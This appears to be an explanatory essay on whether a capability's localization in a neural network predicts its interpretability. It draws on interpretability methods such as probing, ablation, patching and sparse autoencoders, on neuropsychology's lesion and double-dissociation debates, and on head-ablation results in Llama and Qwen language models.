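# Does the localization of a capability predict how hard it is to interpret?

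## What do localized, distributed and interpretable mean for a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. A training process adjusts these numbers until the program does its task well. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the procedures the network learns, and they mostly do not know what those procedures are. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that aims to identify these procedures by explaining a network's behaviour through its internal computations.

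Interpretability research has had uneven results so far. Researchers can explain step by step how small networks perform modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. They can do much the same for induction, in which a language model continues a passage that occurred earlier in the text. No one has explained in similar detail how a large model plans or what makes it honest or dishonest. A common explanation is that addition and induction depend on a few parts of the network, while planning and values such as honesty are spread over so many parts that nobody can trace them. If that is right, researchers could predict how hard a capability will be to explain by measuring how concentrated it is.

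A capability is something a model can do, defined by its performance on a stated set of inputs. It is localized if it depends on a small share of the units under consideration, and distributed if it depends on many of them and no small subset accounts for most of the effect. It is interpretable if people can state its mechanism and predict how it will behave on new inputs and after changes to the network. Each definition leaves choices open, such as which units to count and how to test for dependence, and much of the disagreement about localization comes from making these choices differently.

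### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that researchers often study, the list has 2,304 entries. The vector passes through a stack of layers (26 in this model), and each layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write it as a plain sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer L is

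h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (A_L + M_L),

where h₀ is the token's starting vector and A and M are the contributions of the two kinds of machinery in each layer.

The A terms come from attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give the other tokens it can draw on, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. The M terms come from MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each token separately. An MLP layer expands the vector into a longer list of intermediate numbers, applies a simple function to each, such as setting negative values to zero, and compresses the list back to the vector's original length. Each intermediate number is the activation of one neuron.

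Heads, MLP layers and neurons are components, parts of the network as its designers built it. Because their outputs add up, researchers can study what each one contributed. But components and jobs don't necessarily match one to one. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that these components are not the natural units for dividing up a network. Single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to extend over several layers.

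### Four tests and their limits

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model distinguishes favourable from unfavourable film reviews. Probing is the test that takes the least work. The researcher records internal activations on labelled reviews, trains a simple classifier (the probe) to predict the label from them, and tests it on reviews it has not seen. High accuracy shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, since a representation can hold information that no later computation uses. The probe may also have picked up a correlated property or, if it is powerful enough, learned to compute the label itself. Barez and colleagues describe one safeguard, which is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. Low accuracy is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because a different probe might have found it.

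Ablation, or lesioning, means switching off part of a network, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and measuring what the network can no longer do. Barez and colleagues score how necessary a set of components is as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. If accuracy drops from 90% to 30%, the score is two thirds. To score sufficiency, they switch off everything except the set. If accuracy is then 45%, the set alone supports half of the original performance. Ablation can show that the network depends on a part, but not what the part contributes. If performance doesn't drop, that is only weak evidence that the part wasn't involved, because another component may carry the same information, or later components may make up for the loss (self-repair).

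In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in the property of interest and copies an internal state from one run into the other. Say the model gives the answer "favourable" a probability of 0.1 on a bad review and 0.9 on a good one. If copying one layer's state from the good run into the bad run raises the probability to 0.7, the patch recovers (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 75%, of the difference. Patching is more informative than ablation because it tests whether the output changes with the content of the state. But the result applies only to that pair of inputs and that place in the network. A patch can also work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, so a successful patch may make a part seem more important than it usually is.

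In steering, researchers add a direction to a model's activations and observe how its behaviour changes. A direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons, treated as a single axis along which activations vary. Researchers often obtain one by subtracting the average activation on unfavourable reviews from the average on favourable ones. If adding the direction reliably makes the model's text warmer, the direction has causal influence. This doesn't show that the model ordinarily produces warm text this way, because adding the direction may change several features at once, and a direction that works on one kind of prompt can fail on another.

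### The hypothesis that concentrated skills are easier to explain

The field's standard method gives some initial reason to think that distributed capabilities are harder to interpret. A researcher finds the component with the largest effect on the output, then the components that feed into that one, and so on. The result is a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out a task. This method suits a task that runs through a dozen attention heads, but when thousands of neurons each contribute a little, every step branches into thousands of others and ablating any single neuron hardly changes the output. In a 2023 study of how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind remarked that approximately all existing work of this kind exploited sparse circuits, and that the field did not really know how to deal with distributed ones.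 Researchers have developed more methods since, but Barez and colleagues still list computations distributed across many components among the reasons mechanistic analysis scales poorly.

The remark is also a reason for caution, because if the available tools work only on sparse circuits, most explained capabilities will be sparse circuits, whether or not sparse circuits are easier to understand once found. Localization might only make a mechanism easier to find, in which case better search tools would weaken the correlation between localization and interpretability. Or a third property, such as how short a complete description of the mechanism can be, might make a capability both localized and possible to explain. The informative cases are therefore capabilities whose location is known but whose workings are not, and capabilities that people understand even though they involve much of the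 network.

### Reading, intervening and editing

The location of a capability can mean at least three things: where in the network someone can read the relevant information, where an intervention changes the behaviour, or which weights someone could alter to change the behaviour permanently while leaving the rest of the model as it was. Researchers use probes to study the first, and ablation and patching to study the second. Evidence for one of these does not carry over to the others. For example, a probe can succeed on information that the model ignores. One family of editing methods finds the layer where an intervention most affects a fact, then rewrites the weights at that layer. However, *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a paper on a tool for exploring where models hold facts, cites a 2023 finding that the best layer to edit is largely unrelated to the layer identified by intervention.

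Even within one sense of localization, a claim that a skill is localized means little unless it specifies the kind of unit and how many of them it allows. One layer of Gemma 2 2B is about 4% of its layers and carries the model's whole 2,304-number state for every token, while one neuron is far smaller. A skill that depends on a single layer could still involve every neuron in that layer. A useful report gives the share of the effect that a given number of units accounts for, and compares it with the share for a random set of the same size.

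The layer that a method identifies can also depend on the input. *KnowledgeDebugger* applied causal tracing, a form of activation patching that damages the model's representation of a subject and then restores internal states to see which ones bring back the right answer. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the method identified layer 16 when the prompt said that the tower "is in the middle of" a city, layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a prompt about the "most iconic structure". Two wordings about the Space Needle in Seattle gave layers 18 and 14. These few examples are not a systematic survey, but they show that "the layer where the model stores this fact" may not be well defined unless the wording is specified. The tracing may still be right about a broad band of middle layers.

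### One feature, four neurons

Localization also depends on whether the units are neurons or directions. A feature is a property that the network represents, often as a direction. For example, a feature might have the direction (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) across four neurons, so that each neuron's activation is 1/2 when the feature is present with strength 1. The feature's strength is the sum of each activation times the matching entry of the direction, which is 4 × 1/4 = 1. Ablating one neuron lowers this sum to 3/4. Removing the direction, by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it, lowers the sum to zero.

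Whether this feature is localized depends on what one counts. Physicists have a standard measure for such questions, the participation ratio, which estimates how many units take a significant part in a pattern. For a vector of length 1 with entries v₁ to vₙ, *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) defines it as

P = 1 / (v₁⁴ + v₂⁴ + … + vₙ⁴).

In the example, each fourth power is 1/16 and they sum to 1/4, so P is 4, meaning all four neurons take part. If we rotate the coordinate system so that its first axis points along the feature, the feature becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and P is 1, although the network has not changed. *Information Flow in Interaction Networks* (2011) uses a slightly different formula, the squared sum of the absolute entries divided by the sum of their squares, which also gives 4 and 1 here. The two formulas disagree when the nonzero entries differ in size.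 For entries in the proportion 3 to 1, the first gives about 1.2 units and the second 1.6, so the number of participating units also depends on which formula is used.

Research on modular addition has applied this measure to real networks. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) rewrites a network's first-layer weights in terms of frequencies, much as a sound wave can be split into pure tones. The weights start out random, spread about evenly over the frequencies, and after training they concentrate on a few. The paper tracks this with the inverse participation ratio (in its simplest form 1/P, so higher means more concentrated). It finds that the ratio's growth speeds up sharply around the time the network begins to solve sums it was not trained on. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also uses the ratio to follow this process. Someone who looked only for a few important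 neurons could miss this structure, which appears when the weights are written in terms of frequencies.

The word "localized" is meaningful only if the choice of coordinates is restricted. Any single pattern has a participation ratio of 1 in a coordinate system built around it, so if every change of coordinates were allowed, every feature would be localized. Two criteria restrict the choice. First, one coordinate system should make many features compact across many inputs. Frequencies meet this criterion for modular addition, because the same few serve every sum. Second, some coordinates matter to the network's computation. As Barez and colleagues explain, nothing in the residual stream singles out its individual axes, so a rotation there loses nothing. An MLP layer, however, applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the neuron axes do affect the computation. A rotation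 there can make it easier to describe what the layer represents but harder to describe how the layer computes it.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The four neurons can represent more than one feature. The directions (1/2, 1/2, −1/2, −1/2), (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2) and (1/2, −1/2, −1/2, 1/2) are all at right angles to the first direction and to one another, so a network could use all four without the features interfering with one another. Every neuron would then respond to four unrelated properties, and ablating one would damage all four features. A single rotation would still align each feature with its own axis.

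Four dimensions have no room for a fifth feature's direction at right angles to the other four, so it must overlap with some of them. Suppose it lies along the first neuron alone. Whenever the original feature is present with strength 1, a reading of the fifth feature gives 1/2, even if the fifth is absent. Storing more features than there are neurons is called superposition. The network can tolerate such errors if few features are active at once, and in thousands of dimensions a very large number of directions can be nearly at right angles, which keeps the errors small. Superposition makes the researcher's work harder because no rotation will separate the features. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to many things are weak evidence for it, because the four neurons in the earlier example also do so without superposition.

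If superposition is common, researchers need a list of more directions than there are neurons, and they usually get one by training a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder takes an activation vector, computes a strength for each direction in a large learned list, keeps most of the strengths at zero, and tries to rebuild the vector as the sum of the few directions that remain. Training reduces the reconstruction error and limits the number of active directions, either by penalizing the total strength or by keeping only the largest few strengths (the TopK design). In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained lists of 73,728 directions on Gemma 2 2B, 32 for every dimension of the residual stream, with target averages of between 80 and 320 active at a time. People then label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it. A capability that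 involves thousands of neurons may depend on only a few dozen of these directions, and much recent evidence for localization takes this form.

That evidence depends on the list of features being reliable, and there are several reasons to doubt such lists. One is that they are not unique. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, repeated the training on the same model and data with a different random starting point. In a list of about 131,000 features for Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% appeared in both runs. They conclude that such a list should be seen as a practically useful way to divide up the activations rather than the full set of features that the model "truly" uses.

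In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, and the average feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. The unstable features mattered little individually: removing four times as many of them did less damage than removing stable ones. Together, the unstable features of one run covered much the same region of the activation space as those of another, mostly along different axes. A claim that a capability depends on a certain region may therefore be sound even if the number of features involved is partly an accident of the run.

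The features that most affect a model's predictions recur across runs less often than other features do. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much the model's predictions suffered when they ablated each one. In five models, between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 features, on average, had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50. They trace the problem to a few extremely large activations, which make one direction account for up to 99.9% of all the variation. An autoencoder can assemble that direction from many different sets of partly aligned features, and each run produces a different set. The autoencoder therefore has the same ambiguity as the four neurons, which it was supposed to remove. Removing the dominant direction before training raised the share of top features that recur from between 4% and 39.5% to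 between 73% and 99.5%. The result is compatible with that of Gerasimov and colleagues, since the affected features make up only about 1% of the list. But researchers who want to show that a capability is localized tend to pick from these top features.

Another doubt is whether the features that autoencoders find are real. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When the features varied in frequency, as they do in language, all four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In a second experiment, on real models, they froze parts of the autoencoder at random values so that it could hardly learn meaningful features. The partly frozen versions scored 0.87 on a standard interpretability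 measure, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted edits, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. Good scores on the usual benchmarks are therefore not enough to show that trained features are meaningful, though they may be.

Even a sensible feature can miss some of the cases it seems to cover. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that does not activate on the word "short", because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed that case. Ablating the general feature would leave part of the skill intact, making the skill look more redundant than it is.

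### Degrees of interpretive success

The other half of the hypothesis, "easier to explain", needs an equally careful definition. Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: break it into parts, describe what each part does, and check the descriptions. Researchers can stop at any step and still report a success, so it helps to distinguish four degrees of explanation.

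At the lowest level, location, researchers know which components, directions or features matter for a capability, and perhaps at which layer. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful starting point, but write that it does not by itself show how the model computes anything and that a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

Control means being able to switch a behaviour on or off, or turn it up or down, without disturbing much else. The last condition matters because enough damage will remove almost any capability. Control does not require an explanation, since a direction obtained by subtracting one average from another can work well even if the person using it doesn't know why.

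At the third degree, the explanation lets people predict what the model will do on inputs they have not tried, and what will happen if they change a given part. Barez and colleagues propose to measure this directly, by having people forecast the model's behaviour with and without the explanation and comparing their accuracy. If the forecasts are right 60% of the time without it and 85% with it, the explanation improves accuracy by 25 percentage points. If the two figures are equal, the explanation has not helped people predict the model's behaviour.

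The fourth is a full account of the algorithm. People can explain what each part computes and why the parts together produce the right answer, in enough detail to write out the procedure and compare it with the network stage by stage. The account should pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency and cover most of the inputs that define the capability. Many accounts don't cover enough inputs, because parts outside the proposed circuit handle unusual cases or act as backups.

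The degrees are not strictly ordered, since a person may be able to predict a behaviour that nobody can yet control. Authors also differ on what counts as understanding. Sharkey and colleagues define it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms either to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, so reliable control based on that knowledge would count. The stricter sense of "interpretable", which requires a stated mechanism and correct predictions about new inputs and changes, is partly met at the third degree and fully met only at the fourth.

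What the hypothesis claims depends on the degree of interpretability. At the first degree, it is nearly true by definition, because showing that a capability is localized means finding its location. At the second, it is plausible because a small part of the network is easier to target without side effects. It is a substantive claim only at the third and fourth degrees, where it implies that knowing a skill depends on twelve attention heads or one direction makes it more likely that someone can also explain what those parts compute.

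## What can lesions and double dissociations prove?

Neuroscientists lesioned animals and examined patients with brain damage long before anyone ablated a neuron in a language model. Most of their arguments about what damage can show also apply to neural networks. Networks are easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can switch off exactly one part, restore it and try again.

### From Broca to Teuber

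*Network Neuroscience and the Adapted Mind* traces the dispute over localization back more than two centuries to Franz Joseph Gall, who assigned each mental faculty its own brain region, and his opponents, who thought the regions were interchangeable. The French surgeon Paul Broca later found much better evidence for localization. In 1861 he examined a patient named Leborgne, who seemed to understand speech but could say little except "tan". After Leborgne died, Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe and went on to collect similar cases. In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients with roughly the opposite problem, who spoke fluently but made little sense and understood poorly. Their damage was further back in the brain.

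The American psychologist Karl Lashley came to a very different view after training rats to run mazes and removing varying amounts of their cortex. He reported in 1929 that their errors depended on how much tissue he removed and hardly at all on where he removed it from. He drew two principles from this. Mass action means that the loss of performance grows with the amount of tissue destroyed. Equipotentiality means that any intact part of an area can perform the function of the whole area.

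The maze results don't rule out localized functions, however. A rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements. If each of these senses had its own place in the cortex, a lesion almost anywhere would remove some of the rat's cues, and a larger lesion would remove more. A task that uses many functions can therefore show mass action even if each function is strictly localized.

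In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber argued that evidence for separate functions should take the form of a double dissociation, in which damage to A impairs task 1 but not task 2, while damage to B impairs task 2 but not task 1. Here is an example with invented scores, for tasks on which undamaged people get 90%.

| | Producing speech | Understanding speech |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to A | 30% | 90% |
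| Damage to B | 90% | 30% |

### Why one dissociation is not enough

The top row alone is a single dissociation. It might mean that A is specific to producing speech, or that producing speech is harder. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) compares this to a knee injury that prevents running but not normal walking, although both use the knee.

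The bottom row rules this explanation out. If both tasks draw on a single resource, and having more of it never lowers either score, then damage to A must have left less of it than damage to B did, because the score for producing speech is lower after damage to A. Understanding should then be no better after damage to A than after damage to B, but it is 90% after damage to A and 30% after damage to B.

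The argument works only if each patient outperforms the other on one of the tasks. Suppose one patient scores 80% on producing speech and 60% on understanding it, and another scores 20% and 40%. Their strengths are opposite, but the first patient is better at both tasks, and a single resource could explain all four scores if production falls faster than understanding as the resource declines. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, calls this a resource artefact and says it is rather easy to produce in neural networks.

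Even the stronger pattern could come from a single process that helps one task and hinders the other. A tendency to answer quickly, for instance, could raise the score on a timed test and lower it on a test of accuracy. In 1988, John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter criterion, the reversed association, which needs at least three conditions. The two scores must change in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. No single process can produce both patterns if each score always rises, or always falls, as the process gets stronger. Kadlec and van Rooij accept a reversed association as sufficient evidence for at least two processes. It doesn't show whether those processes occupy different places.

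### Double dissociations without modules

Many neuropsychologists take a double dissociation as evidence of modules, separate parts that each do one job. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, challenged that inference with a word-reading neural network that modelled two real patients. One patient read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, and the other read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

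As Bullinaria describes it, the network had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for sounds, and it learned 40 words. Signals passed from letters to meaning through a small hidden layer. A group of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and pulled a rough meaning towards the nearest one the network had learned. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so the network relied more on the clean-up units for concrete words and more on the direct path from the letters for abstract ones. Cutting connections on the direct path mainly impaired performance on abstract words, and cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired performance on concrete words, even though no part of the network was reserved for either kind.

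Bullinaria replies that the two sets of connections do contribute to abstract and concrete words to different degrees, and that the only disagreement is over whether to call them modules. This seems right, and it shows how much a double dissociation can support. One could correctly conclude from Plaut's lesions that the two sets of connections do different work, but it would be wrong to label them "the abstract-word part" and "the concrete-word part". The network also doesn't show how human brains are arranged. *Is there a semantic system for abstract words?* cites evidence from patients and brain imaging for an additional system for abstract concepts.

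Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network, with 51 letter units connected directly to 113 meaning units, which were also connected to one another. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections among meaning units produced larger deficits only for concrete words. Damage to the connections between letter and meaning units usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the hundred copies showed the opposite. Malharin and colleagues count this as a double dissociation within a single set of connections, because the usual logic requires only one case of each kind.

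That rule is too lenient. If random damage pushes the difference between two scores up or down by chance, a hundred trials will probably include cases on both sides. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, make this argument about a single-route network whose apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. Neuropsychology is especially prone to this problem because the patients with the clearest dissociations become the best known. With a network, a researcher can repeat the lesion many times and report the whole distribution.

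Network size also affects whether damage produces a double dissociation. Bullinaria trained networks with 100 hidden neurons on regular items, which follow a common rule, and irregular ones, which don't. The networks learned the regular items sooner and lost them later under damage, which is only a single dissociation. Smaller networks can produce convincing double dissociations because one neuron may contribute so much to an output that it acts as a module. In earlier work with Nick Chater, Bullinaria found that these double dissociations turned into single ones as the networks became more distributed. However, Bullinaria concedes that damage spread over a fully distributed network can produce a strong double dissociation between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones.

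### The case for keeping double dissociations

The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice defended the use of double dissociations in 1988, while admitting that systems without modules could also produce dissociations. One of his examples was a brain area that forms a topographic map of the visual field. Damage at one end removes sight on one side, and damage at the other end removes it on the other side, although the whole area does the same kind of computation. But Shallice knew of no strong double dissociation from two lesions within a properly distributed network.

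According to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (Ramminger, Peper and Wendt, 2023), Shallice also considered the philosopher Jerry Fodor's definition of modules as innate, hard-wired and largely closed to outside information too rigid for neuropsychology. He required only that two subsystems work on at least partly different principles and that one can run without the other, if less efficiently. Plaut's network is much less of a counterexample under this looser standard.

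*From Action to Cognition* offers another defence, that the main contribution of lesion studies has been to break functions into sub-components rather than to identify specialized brain areas. That may be a fair account of neuropsychology, but it gives up the claim that matters most for localization, that the damage shows where something happens.

Dunn and Kirsner returned to the question in a 2003 *Cortex* editorial, *What can we infer from double dissociations?*, and other researchers replied in the same issue. Chater noted that even a single dissociation can be informative. For example, some neural-network models of reading have trouble explaining patients who can still read most real words but struggle with invented ones. But he concluded that double dissociation, as a general principle, can't reliably reveal cognitive structure, and that each case has to be judged on its merits alongside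 other evidence. Most defenders of double dissociations could accept this, since they can treat them as useful evidence without claiming they are proof.

Double dissociations can also fail to reveal modules that exist. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* argues that this is the typical result in a modular system, using the example of a simple electrical system lesioned part by part. Separate structures don't guarantee separate functions either. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built networks from two groups of 25 neurons and gave each group its own handwritten digit to recognize. The groups specialized only weakly even when about nine in ten of the possible connections between them were missing.

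### Backups and paradoxical lesions

A more basic difficulty is that the effect of one lesion can depend on the state of the rest of the brain. Malcolm Young and colleagues made this argument against both single and double dissociations in 2000. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) summarizes it and gives the Sprague effect as an example. Damage to a cat's visual cortex on one side impairs its vision, and a second lesion, in a midbrain structure on the other side, partly restores it. The second lesion shows that the remaining circuits can support much of the lost ability without the damaged cortex, although the first lesion alone would have suggested that the cortex was necessary.

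According to Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, Lashley had similarly observed that deficits often disappear when the input or context changes, or after further lesions. Seghier and Price prefer to call a region "critical" rather than "necessary", partly because patients recover and different people can use different regions for the same ability. A trained network with fixed weights can't recover by relearning after a lesion, but self-repair can still hide the loss.

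Redundancy is the simplest case of interacting parts. In the table, one system can do a task with either part A or part B, and the other needs both. A score of 1 means success and 0 means failure.

| Parts left intact | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the redundant system, lesioning either A or B alone leaves the score at 1, but lesioning both drops it to 0. A researcher who tried only one lesion at a time would conclude that neither part matters.

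The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, shares out the credit fairly in such cases. Imagine starting with every part switched off and restoring the parts one by one. A part's contribution is the change in score when it comes back, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. If v is the score with the stated parts intact, then for two parts

Shapley value of A = ½ [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)].

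In the redundant system this is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½, and B also gets ½. The values add up to the score with all the parts minus the score with none.

The system that needs both parts gives ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0), which is also ½. A and B therefore each have a Shapley value of ½ in both systems, although a single lesion has no effect on the redundant system and removes the capability in the other. One can distinguish the systems by subtracting what each part contributes without the other from what the pair contributes together. This gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the redundant system and 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for the system that needs both parts. A negative result indicates redundancy, and a positive one indicates that the parts achieve more together than separately.

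These calculations quickly become impractical, since n parts have 2ⁿ possible combinations of lesions. Zavaglia and colleagues had data on 148 stroke patients and divided each side of the brain into eight regions, which makes 256 combinations per side. They had fewer than 80 patients for each side, so they trained a model to predict the missing scores. Strokes also affect distant, intact areas by cutting their connections. *Brain disconnections link structural connectivity with function and behaviour* (Thiebaut de Schotten, Foulon and Nachev, 2020) mapped such disconnections from 1,333 strokes.

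### Lesioning a microprocessor

Nobody understands the brain well enough to check whether a lesion study's conclusions are right. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the Apple I's processor, which engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 of the chip's switching transistors and treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours.

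Jonas and Kording lesioned each transistor in a simulated microprocessor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the system could still draw the first frame of each of three games. The lesion made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 lesions stopped two games, and 186 stopped just one. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) A transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needs and another that only *Space Invaders* needs would make a textbook double dissociation.

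Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading". The chip's transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and none are specific to *Donkey Kong*. Whether a game fails to start depends on which of those functions it uses. The lesion results hold for these three games but are unlikely to apply to others. Recordings were similarly misleading. The activity of five transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, though none of them was directly involved in setting it.

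One could object that the experiment was an unfair test of lesions. A whole game, like a maze, is a poor choice of task because it mixes many operations. A transistor stuck on may also disrupt its neighbours, which is different from being absent. Jonas and Kording partly agree. They write that the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. But choosing such a task requires some idea of what the system computes, which limits the method.

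### Lesioning a game-playing network

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) lesioned a neural network small enough to test thoroughly. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce it, and it plays *Space Invaders* with 12 input neurons, six outputs (one for each action) and a single neuron in between, joined by 51 connections. It scored 337 on average, better than random play (148) but far below people (1,652).

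They first removed each neuron and each connection one at a time, and ran 512 trials of 16 games each for every lesion. They then estimated Shapley values by sampling 1,000 random orders for the neurons and for the connections, covering about 70,000 different combinations of lesions.

The most damaging single lesion cut the connection from neuron 0, one of the outputs, back to itself. Yet removing neuron 0 entirely, along with all 11 of its connections including that one, did no harm. With combined lesions, neuron 0 ranked as the most important neuron and its self-connection as the most important connection. A connection from one of the inputs to neuron 0, which had seemed irrelevant when cut alone, received a large negative value.

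Neuron 0 was the output for "no action". The input excited it, and its self-connection inhibited it. Without the self-connection, the network did nothing too often and lost points. When the input was removed as well, the inhibition was no longer needed, and the network played normally again.

A simplified calculation reproduces the pattern. If normal play scores 1 and freezing scores 0, the network scores 1 with both connections, 1 with only the self-connection, 0 with only the input, and 1 with neither. The self-connection's Shapley value is then ½(1 − 1) + ½(1 − 0) = ½, and the input's is ½(0 − 1) + ½(1 − 1) = −½. Evolution had left the harmful input connection in place and added the self-connection, which cancels its effect.

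Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results, but whether "biased" is the right word depends on the question. A single lesion gives the exact effect of removing neuron 0 alone from the working network, which is zero. The Shapley value averages over thousands of heavily damaged networks that would never otherwise exist. It is a better guide to which parts deserve a closer look, and Fakhar and Hilgetag used it that way. They found the explanation by recording the activity of the neurons they had picked out with it, and they state that the value does not show what any part computes.

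### Location without mechanism

A reliable double dissociation shows that two parts contribute differently to two tasks, and combined lesions can reveal backups and parts that cancel each other out. But neither method shows what a part does, and neither does a single ablation. For example, lesioning either a transistor that carries the clock signal or one that helps add two numbers could stop every game, so the two would have identical scores.

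Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that all those with faulty displays have damaged video cards. This conclusion is correct, unlike the label "*Donkey Kong* transistor", but it does not explain how a video card produces a picture.

The microprocessor is also evidence that people can understand a capability that isn't concentrated in a few parts. Each game depends on at least 1,560 of the 3,510 transistors, or 44%, so running *Donkey Kong* is a distributed capability at the level of transistors. Yet undergraduates learn how such a chip works, because the transistors form adders, registers and other pieces that people can understand one at a time, and every program reuses the same pieces. Engineers designed the chip that way, however, and training won't necessarily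 build a neural network out of similar pieces.

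## How localized are the capabilities of language models?

Some of a language model's skills depend on very few of its parts, even though training does not require the model to keep skills in separate places. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads behind mathematics, writing code, swearing and rhyming in six open Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Removing five heads from Qwen 2.5 7B cut its score on grade-school maths problems from 82.6% to an average of 22.1%, but its scores on four general tests of language, reasoning and knowledge fell by only about one point.

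### Finding five heads among a thousand

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads. The straightforward way to find the five that matter most for a skill is to ablate each head in turn, leave off the one whose removal hurts performance most, and repeat the search with the rest. That takes about 5,000 tests of the model. Bair and colleagues needed between 100 and 400 because they used compressed sensing, a signal-processing technique that recovers a long list of numbers from a few measurements if most of the numbers are close to zero.

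In each test they set the outputs of a random 1% to 10% of the heads to zero and measured the model's score on a small sample of questions. A regression then gave each head an effect, and predicted the score in each test as the intact score plus the effects of the ablated heads. For example, if a model normally scores 80 and two of the ablated heads have effects of −20 and −10, the predicted score is 50. The regression chooses the effects that minimize

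½ × (average squared prediction error) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the effects).

The second term penalizes every nonzero effect with weight λ, so most heads end up with an effect of zero. The skill depends most on the heads with the most negative effects.

The table gives average scores on maths word problems and short Python programs before and after removing five heads. "General loss" is the average drop on the four general tests, rounded to the nearest point.

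| Model | Maths | General loss | Code | General loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 → 10.1 | 1 | 32.2 → 25.3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 → 24.8 | 1 | 46.2 → 35.8 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 → 37.8 | 1 | 58.4 → 46.7 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5 → 31.9 | 1 | 53.6 → 4.6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6 → 22.1 | 1 | 37.6 → 2.7 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8 → 22.5 | 0 | 36.0 → 0.0 | 2 |

The maths heads seem to matter for arithmetic itself, not just for reading word problems. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating heads found with word problems also cut the score on bare sums by 64 points, from 85.3%.

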